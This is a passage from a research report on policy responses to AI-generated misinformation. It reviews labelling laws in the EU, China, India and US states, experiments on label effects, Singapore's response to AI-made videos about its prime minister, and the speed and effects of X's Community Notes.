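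The exemptions leave large gaps. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt. A commuter who makes a fake video of a station manager and posts it for fun has no duty under Article 50 to label it, though an influencer who regularly earns money from such videos does. The company behind the AI tool must still put a hidden mark in the commuter's video, but Article 50 doesn't require platforms to look for the mark or show viewers a label. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, deals with large platforms.

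China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require platforms to check uploads for AI-generated content (English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). Companies that generate content must add a hidden label to the file and, for many kinds of content, a visible one. If a platform finds the hidden label in an upload, it must tell users that AI made the content. If it finds no hidden label but the uploader declares the content as AI-made, it must tell users that AI might have made it. If it only detects traces of AI, it must tell users that it suspects AI made the content. Users must declare AI content, and nobody may remove or fake a label. However, a company may give a user an unlabelled file on request if it explains the user's duty to label and keeps a log for at least six months.

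India's rules came into force on 20 February 2026, ten days after the government issued them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). Platforms must ask users whether a post is AI-made, check the answer with automated tools and label AI-made posts prominently. Business Today (2026) reported that a platform which knowingly allows unlabelled AI content risks losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. India's abandoned fact-check unit relied on the same threat, but platforms now have to judge only whether a post is AI-made. The amendments also cut the time platforms have to act on certain lawful orders from 36 hours to three.

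The United States has no federal law on AI in political advertising, but many states do. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states with laws on political deepfakes in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Maryland became the 30th, with a law effective from 1 June. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, put the total above 30 by the end of June.

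Most of these states require disclosure. California, for example, makes political committees state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Minnesota instead bans circulating unauthorised deepfakes of candidates to injure them or influence an election, even if the deepfakes are labelled. More than half of the state laws Ballotpedia counted apply only within a certain number of days before an election.

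### Persuasion with and without a label

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment on whether labels reduce persuasion. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies on which few Americans hold strong views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

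Most participants believed the label, including 94.6% of those told that AI wrote the message and 89.3% of those told that a human did. But the label made no detectable difference to how much the message persuaded them. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label, with a plausible range from 1.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

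Some features of the experiment probably favoured the AI. The label described it as an expert, which neither the EU icon nor California's disclaimer does. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers had none to notice. And the messages relied on evidence, which may persuade people no matter who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty when AI writes in a more personal, human-sounding style. A label might therefore weaken a rumour written as if by a worried parent more than it would weaken a policy argument.

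*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. They all saw an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page, and for half of them it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a 4-point scale. Support for the policy and general concern about misinformation barely changed.

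Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt used a random sample of the British population, while most labelling experiments use people who volunteer for online surveys. The accuracy penalty they found is therefore fairly credible, though small. It was 0.16 points smaller among people who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. Some of the penalty in 2024 may have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI, and if so, it has probably shrunk since.

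People can doubt an article's accuracy and be just as persuaded by it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest this is because views on a policy rest on longer-held political beliefs, which one cue about the source won't shift. Similarly, corrections in the fact-checking experiments changed beliefs but had little effect on attitudes.

### Disclosing the purpose instead

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the EU's rule on chatbots more directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade on them. They instructed the bot to argue for a given position using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

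The bot behaved identically for everyone. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat, and a banner throughout it. The last group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position (100-point scale) |
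|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards, probably because it told them nothing new. In all three groups, 98% to 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Learning the bot's purpose, which people did not already know, cut its influence roughly in half. People who learned it argued back more in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported harsher penalties for the campaign behind it.

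This result is promising but would be hard to turn into a rule against misinformation. Those running a deceptive campaign have no reason to disclose their instructions honestly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures would have to be binding and open to audit. People may also stop noticing the disclosure after seeing it many times. The experiment didn't compare true and false arguments, so the disclosure may weaken an honest public health campaign as much as a dishonest one.

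The experiment is also weak evidence about posts in a feed, where readers often can't tell who or what made something. In the test by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. A label gives such readers information, yet labels didn't reduce persuasion in that test.

### Videos that viewers know are fake

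In three fairly small experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or a moral wrong. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. When asked afterwards about the person's guilt, most participants still relied on the confession, even among those who said they believed the warning, although a confession known to be fake is worthless as evidence.

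This closely resembles the continued influence effect from the warehouse fire experiments. The warning was tested under favorable conditions, since it came before the falsehood, was about that particular video and convinced many of the viewers. A deepfake label under Article 50 can legally appear as late as the first moment of exposure, and many people on a real platform would not read it.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of general warnings, in which people learned that they might be watching deepfakes. The warnings made them more sceptical, but they couldn't reliably tell which videos were fake, so they doubted the authentic ones as well.

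### Doubting true posts and trusting unlabelled fakes

Wittenberg and colleagues found that AI labels generally reduced belief in misleading AI-made images. But every image in their experiment was both AI-made and misleading, so the experiment couldn't show whether the labels helped people judge truth or just made them distrust anything labelled.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They recruited 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU, and asked them whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. Twelve claims were true and twelve were false, and each set had six posts with human-made images and six with AI-made ones. A control group saw no labels, another group saw a label on every AI-made image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

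Labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI-made images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Only true claims with human-made images were unaffected. People seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true.

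Taken together, the labels made people slightly worse at the task. Discrimination, signal detection theory's measure of skill, was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it does not show that labels do serious harm, but it is still a poor result for a policy meant to protect people from falsehoods.

Outside the laboratory, labels could do more harm by raising doubts about true posts than good by raising doubts about false ones, because most news online is true. That would at least require publishers to use AI-made images often. Most news agencies don't yet illustrate their articles with realistic AI-made images, so the harm today is probably small.

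False claims with real photographs are a bigger worry. People have long passed off genuine pictures of a crowd or a flood as showing some other event, and an AI label doesn't expose this. If the labels make these unlabelled posts look more credible, that is a version of the implied truth effect, which warning labels on false claims can also cause. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may assume that the platform labels all false content, or the labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older tricks.

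The effect may not extend to text. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines and found no spillover onto unlabelled ones. The labels made headlines less credible whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them, apparently because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article. The drop was about a third as large as the drop from a "false" label. For a government choosing between the two, AI labels have the advantage that platforms can apply them automatically, but each one has a much weaker effect.

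Even so, 75.7% of participants who had seen the labels in the image experiment said they would like them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against. They didn't fully trust the labels, though. Even in the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed AI-made images without one.

Marking authentic content might avoid some of these problems. YouTube shows a "captured with a camera" note on some videos whose files contain a record of their origin. Such a mark shows that a camera recorded the scene, but an uploader can still describe the scene falsely.

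### When the label is missing

These experiments mostly assume that AI content is labeled. In the United States, whether a political ad needs a label depends on the state and often on how close the election is. Few viewers will know which rules apply to the ad they are watching, so they can infer little from a missing label.

Labels are also likely to be missing where they matter most, because the people who gain most from omitting them are those making something viewers might believe. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) gives two examples from the 2026 election season: videos that showed Spencer Pratt saving Los Angeles as Batman, and a deepfake that put Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, in a romantic relationship with two Democratic congresswomen. Viewers don't need a label to know that the Batman videos are invented, but they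 might believe the Massie deepfake.

On social media, labels depend heavily on what users disclose. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic content, and that the platforms usually label the output of their own AI tools automatically. Some also read the signed records that other companies' tools attach to files, but these are easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy them. Software can instead look for traces of AI in the image itself, but it does poorly on images from models that are new to it.

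Hidden marks in text are at an earlier stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its Claude models. But people can avoid such marks by thoroughly rewording the text or by using a freely downloadable model that doesn't add them.

False alarms also cause problems for platforms. Meta first labelled images "Made with AI", then changed the wording to "AI info" after users complained that the label appeared on pictures they considered their own work. The new wording is less likely to insult photographers, but it is vaguer.

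Pressure on Meta has since come from the other direction. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, criticised the company in September 2026. In December Meta limited recommendations of realistic AI-made images that lack a label. The limit reduces how many people see an image instead of relying on a label to change their minds. It also gives people who post AI images a reason to disclose them. But Meta can apply the limit only to images that it recognises as AI-made, and it is weakest at recognising those whose makers have removed the record and not disclosed that they used AI.

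## Can mandated corrections cover the volume of AI-made falsehoods?

Ministers can't correct AI-made falsehoods one by one, because software produces them far faster than officials can handle cases. They could probably correct the few claims that most of them repeat. Ministers issued no corrections in response to a run of AI-made videos about Singapore's prime minister, the clearest test so far.

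### The videos about Lawrence Wong

In late 2025, Chinese-language videos with invented news about Singapore began to appear on YouTube. The Singapore broadcaster CNA spent three weeks analysing nearly 300 of them, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*. The videos came from more than 30 channels and had computer-generated Mandarin voice-overs and subtitles in traditional Chinese characters. Seven in ten attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. Some video titles called him the "shortest-serving PM" or said he had "fallen from power", according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026).

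The videos drew millions of views, though experts told CNA that bots might account for some of the views. Singapore's schools and newspapers use simplified characters, so some of the intended viewers may have been in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The channels added many hashtags naming Singapore or Wong, which made the fakes appear in Chinese-language YouTube searches.

In RSIS's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026), Benjamin Ang cites researchers who found that AI tools such as DeepSeek could automate the script, narration, editing and captions of a 20-minute video for one to two US dollars. Making 300 videos of that length would cost $300 to $600, and an official would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, just to watch them.

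Fadli Fawzi, an opposition MP, asked why ministers had not ordered a correction. MDDI replied that people living in Singapore would recognise the stories as made up, and that CNA and the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao had reported the government's statement. YouTube had also removed most of the videos and accounts the government knew about, for breaking its rules on misinformation and spam. The ministry acknowledged that similar videos and accounts had resurfaced.

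Google, which owns YouTube, closed several accounts within 12 hours of hearing about them, The Online Citizen reported. Removal also handles volume better than correction, because a platform can close a whole channel for spam without deciding which of its claims are false. YouTube told CNA that it had terminated the flagged channels under its policies on "spam, scams, or other deceptive practices", according to Malay Mail. But removing the videos did not correct them for people who had already watched. A minister could have ordered YouTube to notify those viewers, as MDDI did with Meta and X over Sammy Obeid's posts.

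The claim that the videos were obviously false is harder to assess. In May, another opposition MP, Sylvia Lim, asked whether the government tests political deepfakes on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are too obviously false to need a correction. MDDI (2026) answered that it weighs a range of factors in each case and recognises that some people are less confident at telling fact from falsehood online, but it didn't mention any tests.

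Even a willing minister could not have issued a separate order for each of the 300 videos. Ministers issued 190 correction orders of all kinds between 2019 and July 2026. At the usual rate of 14 cases a year, handling each video as its own case would have taken about 21 years.

The government didn't noticeably speed up afterwards. The Online Citizen put the official tally at 89 cases and 39 targeted correction directions in early March 2026. By 1 July there were 92 cases but still only 39 targeted directions, the orders best suited to anonymous foreign channels. The Online Citizen also pointed out that in 2019 K Shanmugam, then law minister, had presented bots, trolls and fake accounts as the law's main targets. The outlet isn't neutral, since it has received many directions itself, but the comparison is fair.

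### Later campaigns

CNA has reported three more campaigns since then. In July, *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) described videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. Two weeks later, *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) covered videos that used the Alibaba founder's likeness to mix praise of Singapore with falsehoods. In October, *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026) reported posts that tied Singapore to a fall in Indonesia's stock market and to a secret meeting that never took place. CNA's summary of the October findings doesn't mention AI.

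The last column of this table divides the views by the number of items.

| Campaign | Videos or posts | Total views | Average views each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Singapore, YouTube | Nearly 300 | Millions | About 7,000 or more |
| AI-made women, TikTok | About 500 | More than 3 million | About 6,000 |
| Fake Jack Ma, YouTube | About 260 | More than 1 million | About 4,000 |
| Indonesian affairs, several platforms | Nearly 400 | Nearly 12 million | About 30,000 |

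Platforms count views differently, and Indonesia has far more people than Singapore, so the averages are only roughly comparable. Still, the three campaigns that relied on AI video got fairly small audiences per item.

Platforms tended to act only after journalists had found the accounts. *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (Thairath Online, 2026) reports that TikTok closed two sample accounts after CNA sent it information about a network of at least 30, which had been posting since October 2025. In the United States, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (Semafor, 2026) reports that YouTube closed 20 channels after a news site had named 13 of them. The channels belonged to a network of hired presenters who read AI-written political scripts, many of them inaccurate.

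Singapore has no official count of AI-made falsehoods. In July Goh Pei Ming, a minister of state, told parliament that more fake content, some of it AI-made, was entering the country's online space (Hamzah, *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*, 2026). The same day, the home affairs minister said that the police don't track reports of deepfakes impersonating public figures, because identifying AI content often takes detailed forensic work (MHA, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*, 2026).

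### Counting claims instead of videos

Comparing 300 videos with 14 cases a year overstates the problem, because the videos made far fewer than 300 claims. Malay Mail reports that the main ones were that Wong's predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to remove him, that competition from a Chinese port would ruin Singapore's economy, and that Singapore was an American pawn or, in other videos, had betrayed the United States. The Online Citizen adds the claim of a mass exodus of Fortune 500 companies. If each of these five claims needed its own case, they would take up about a third of a normal year's work, which is a lot but not impossible.

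Ang's team at RSIS found that the channels often used the same script word for word, even when the pictures differed. This reuse makes the claims easier to group, and an official who has checked one script has in effect checked all its copies.

Belief depends on how often people see false claims, not on how many files contain them. If three of 100 false videos got 90% of the views, correction notices on those three would cover 90% of the views.

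POFMA's rarely used general correction direction could answer a claim wherever it appears. For the port story, one notice could have said that Singapore's port handled a record 44.66 million containers in 2025, the official figure CNA used. But most people who saw the notice would never have seen the videos.

### Why one notice per claim isn't enough

Producers can change the details faster than a ministry can check them. The port story first appeared as a warning about competition from Hainan, a Chinese island. On TikTok it became a claim that Singapore's foreign minister had travelled to plead with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route bypassing the port, according to Thairath Online. No such trip took place. A correction about container numbers doesn't refute the second version, even though both versions lead viewers to conclude that Singapore's port is finished.

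Much of the material also contains little that a minister could call false. "Singapore is starting to bleed", a title quoted by RSIS, is a metaphor. "Resignation is a foregone conclusion", the line Fadli asked about, is a prediction, although the invented plot behind it is a claim of fact. Some of the TikTok videos started from the true statistic that Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor since 2013, then argued that Singapore had prospered by aligning itself with China. A minister could correct some of this as misleading, but the more a video relies on interpretation, the more a correction looks like the government arguing with a critic.

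Flattering falsehoods are another difficulty, because a minister would struggle to show that correcting them is in the public interest, even if they lead people to trust the next falsehood. The fake Jack Ma praised Singapore, and Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Analysis of Chinese-language False Information Trends* describes AI-made YouTube videos from 2025 in which other countries endorsed Taiwan's entry into global organisations.

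In one recent case the government blocked the material instead of requiring a correction. In June 2026 the police used the Online Criminal Harms Act, a separate law aimed at online crime, to order YouTube, Facebook and X to disable access to 14 posts targeting Singapore's Indian community (MHA, *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2026). Hamzah reported that the posts suggested Indians were overrunning the country, using selected footage of crowds in Little India and of devotees at a religious festival. A correction could have given the census figures, but it would have left up the footage, which could have been entirely real. Goh Pei Ming said the government had to act firmly because the posts came from abroad and attacked Singapore's multiracial foundations.

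### What repetition does

People tend to believe a claim more when it is repeated, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. They had students rate the truth of plausible statements in several sessions, two weeks apart, and repeated some statements each time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the new ones did not. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

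Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found the same thing with actual fake-news headlines in 2018. A single earlier exposure made a headline seem somewhat more accurate, even when it carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. A viewer who sees the story about Wong's dismissal on a channel with a correction notice may therefore still find it a little more familiar and plausible when it appears on another channel without one.

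Repetition doesn't seem to make obvious nonsense more believable, which would support MDDI's reason for leaving the videos uncorrected. In the same research, repetition didn't increase belief in statements such as "The earth is a perfect square". But Doris Lacassagne, Jérémy Béna and Olivier Corneille (2022) found a small increase in belief even for highly implausible statements when people saw them several times. A prime minister's resignation is also less absurd than such statements, since prime ministers do resign.

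The TikTok network seems to have been built to repeat claims. Thairath Online reports that the network's accounts shared scripts, voices and AI-made faces and posted at similar times, so that one producer could look like many independent sources. Experts at Nanyang Technological University said the aim was to make the claims familiar enough that people would start to doubt the government, not necessarily to make people believe every claim.

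Viewers may also keep watching a video they know is fake. Discussing the Jack Ma videos, Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, concluded that "detection does not equal rejection", according to NUS School of Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*. Similarly, the deepfake confessions influenced people who had believed the warning.

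The first few exposures to a falsehood add the most belief, so the effect of one video can't simply be multiplied by the number of videos. Someone who watches thirty versions is unlikely to be much more convinced than someone who watches ten. Most of the harm from a large campaign probably comes from reaching more people a few times each.

### Does more supply mean more belief?

The best argument against worrying about volume is that few people want more misinformation than they can already find. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that extra supply would spread further only if false content were scarce or if many people were looking for it and couldn't find it. Neither seems to be true. Misinformation was already cheap to make and free to read before generative AI, and most of it went unnoticed.

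The people who consume a lot of misinformation are a small, very active group, distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship rather than better access. Everyone else gets news mostly from a handful of mainstream outlets. Attention is also finite, so a new falsehood mostly competes with old ones. Simon and colleagues add that generative AI helps reliable publishers too. They estimate that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies.

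If people see about as many falsehoods as before, a correction law is easier to apply, because ministers can ignore the thousands of videos that nobody watches.

The argument has held up fairly well for elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. But AI video has become cheaper and more realistic since then, and the best data on it come from X.

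For *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos collected about 150,000 pairs of posts and Community Notes, dated January 2021 to January 2026, in which users had marked an image or video as misleading. They sorted the posts into types with keywords and an AI model, and checked a sample by hand.

| How the image or video misled people | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
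| Real, but in a misleading context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-made | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Miscaptioning still dominates, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. But the number of AI-made items has grown steadily, and faster in recent months, so these averages understate their current share. The growth has often followed the release of new tools, such as OpenAI's video generator Sora 2.

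AI-made falsehoods also attracted more than their share of attention. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all posts in the data, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common. If those ratios held throughout, about a quarter of the viral misleading images and a sixth of the viral misleading videos were AI-made.

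AI's share of misleading posts was smaller in a broader sample, probably because that sample wasn't limited to images and videos. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), X users had flagged manipulated media on 13.07% of the misleading posts, including 61.52% of the AI-generated posts and 9.24% of the others. These figures imply that AI generated about 7% of the misleading posts. Here too, the AI-generated posts drew more engagement than other misleading posts.

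These results are evidence against the idea that AI-made falsehoods are surplus that nobody looks at. They don't refute the claim about demand, because AI-made images may have replaced other misleading ones in the same people's feeds. Settling that would require the total number of views that falsehoods get, which a dataset of user-flagged posts can't provide. Such a dataset also leaves out any fakes good enough that nobody flagged them.

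The Singapore campaigns are mixed evidence on whether more content reaches more people. Their modest views per video suggest that making more doesn't guarantee an audience. But the channels that flooded YouTube's search results reached people who were looking for something else, so at least some of the exposure was due to the number of videos.

Even if total demand for falsehoods is fixed, AI could make corrections less effective by spreading the same views over more items. Suppose people in a country watch false videos a million times a month. Ten correction notices would cover all of those views if ten videos shared them equally, but only 2% if 500 videos did.

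Low costs make that spread more likely, because a video no longer needs a large audience to be worth making. If advertising paid one dollar per thousand views, a two-dollar video would break even at 2,000 views, about half the average for the fake Jack Ma videos. An order to a platform covers only identical copies, so the same script read by a different AI-made face would probably need a new order.

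## Do corrections arrive in time?

Corrections usually arrive after most of a falsehood's audience has seen it. On X, a typical post gets half of its first-day views within about 80 minutes, while a typical correction by other users takes most of a day to appear. Singapore's ministers are probably slower to order corrections. In eleven cases with public dates, the median time from the falsehood to the order was six days.

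### How quickly posts gather views

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (*The Half-Life of a Tweet*, 2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours, then checked them again when the tweets were a day old. They defined a tweet's half-life as the time it took to get half of its 24-hour views. The median half-life was 79.5 minutes. The mean was longer, at 131.6 minutes, because a minority of tweets kept getting views for hours. In another sample, about two-thirds of tweets gained 10% or less in views between the end of their first day and the end of their third.

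These were ordinary tweets, and the median one in the larger sample had only seven views after half an hour. Falsehoods that get corrected have usually reached far more people, and popular posts keep spreading for longer. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) tracked English-language posts for which users had proposed corrections. The posts that ended up with a visible correction took 6.25 hours on average to get half of the reposts they would have after 36 hours.

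A correction on X has to appear within a few hours to reach most of the audience. A correction on YouTube can probably come later, since people find old videos through search.

### How Community Notes picks its corrections

Community Notes is the best-measured large correction system because X publishes the notes, ratings and code. It is voluntary, so it gives only indirect evidence of what a legal order would do, but it gives good evidence of how fast a large system can respond and how a visible correction affects a post's spread.

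Contributors need a six-month history on X and a verified phone number, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). They propose notes on posts they think are misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch. X made the notes visible to all American users in October 2022 and to everyone else that December.

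The software doesn't ask about anyone's politics. It infers viewpoints from the ratings, so two people who keep liking the same notes end up near each other on a scale that runs from negative to positive. The method, introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts each rating like this:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software looks for the values, including each note's helpfulness and viewpoint, that best fit all the ratings. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint term accounts for the split and the note's helpfulness stays low. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is close enough to neutral.

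Suppose two notes answer the Woodlands rumour, and each gets 16 "helpful" ratings and four "not helpful" ones. Ten people from each side rate the first note, and eight on each side find it helpful. With typical settings, its helpfulness score is about 0.43, so X publishes it. The second note's 16 supporters are all on one side and its four critics are all on the other. Its score is about 0.2, so it stays hidden, although a simple majority vote would have treated the two notes the same.

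The formula also makes notes wait. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it treats every note as if it had started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The score works out roughly as

helpfulness = a × k ÷ (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and a is the note's average rating after subtracting the overall average and the effects of leniency and viewpoint. A note with an a of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. With only six ratings it scores 0.24, even if those six people were just as enthusiastic. This stops a handful of friends from pushing a note through, but the post keeps spreading in the meantime.

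X has added other models and rules since 2022. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the current version as still requiring support from both camps.

### What a note does once it appears

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) studied 6,757 posts that got notes in the spring of 2023. They compared each post with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that views, replies, likes and reposts matched until the note went up, and treated any later gap as the note's effect. Over the next 48 hours, the notes reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the notes had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour.

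Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues used a different method on 237,180 cascades (posts and their reposts) from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired posts that got notes with similar posts that didn't, then compared how the number of reposts changed in the two groups after the note appeared. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

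The two estimates are closer than they look. The effect seems to have grown over time, and for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, an earlier version of the other team's analysis found reductions of about 46% to 55%. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore produce similar results. X's recommendation algorithm doesn't penalise posts for carrying a note, so the drop probably comes from users deciding not to share. Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher if a note had just cleared the publication threshold than if it had just missed.

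Neither team measured belief, and a person who stops sharing a claim in public may still believe it. Views also fell much less than reposts, so many people still saw the posts, though now with a note underneath.

Notes have a much smaller effect over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing happens before they appear. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that notes cut total reposts by 11.6%, and Chuai and colleagues estimated 14.9%. These figures are not much higher than the estimated 8% reduction in circulation from fact-checks on Facebook.

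Slaughter and colleagues also sorted the posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared:

| Time from post to note | Change in reposts after the note | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

Posts that got quick notes may also differ from the others in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. But a simulation by Chuai and colleagues also suggests that speed matters. In the simulation, total reposts fell by 52.3% when every note appeared two hours after its post, and notes that appeared more than 24 hours after the post made no statistically significant difference.

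Very late notes may even draw new attention to inactive posts. In the slowest group, posts with notes gained 13.6% more new views and 27.0% more new replies than their comparison posts. But they got fewer likes and reposts, so the extra attention probably wasn't approval.

### Late notes and missing notes

Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. The mean was 62.9 hours because some notes took many days. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median of 15.6 hours for the year to March 2025.

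*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours for January 2021 to January 2025. Laprevotte repeated that figure in November 2026, but it shouldn't be taken as a measure of the system's current speed.

Laprevotte also writes that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. That is roughly right for reposts but probably too high for views. If notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, about a quarter of reposts were still to come when the note appeared. The same calculation for views, using 13.5% and 5.5%, gives about 41%. In 2023, then, around three-fifths of the views on a widely seen post typically came before its note.

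Most proposed Community Notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) counts 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, of which X displayed 10.0%. Truong and colleagues cite a rate of 8.3% for a longer period and say that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note got a published one. Meta, which has adopted X's algorithm, reported publishing about 6% of its notes.

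Many unpublished notes should stay unpublished because they are badly sourced, argue with an opinion, or duplicate a better note. But some good notes go unpublished too. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 American elections that had drawn the most votes. They judged 11 accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, and X had published two. Fact-checks of false claims about election fraud are especially unlikely to be published, because the two sides rarely agree on them.

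Other notes stay undecided because too few people rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undecided notes that had met every main condition except the helpfulness score, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the older notes in that third, 44.3% got no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

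The shortage seems to be getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), users and software submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures suggest that the total number of ratings hardly changed. AI tools now write many of the notes, but people still have to rate them.

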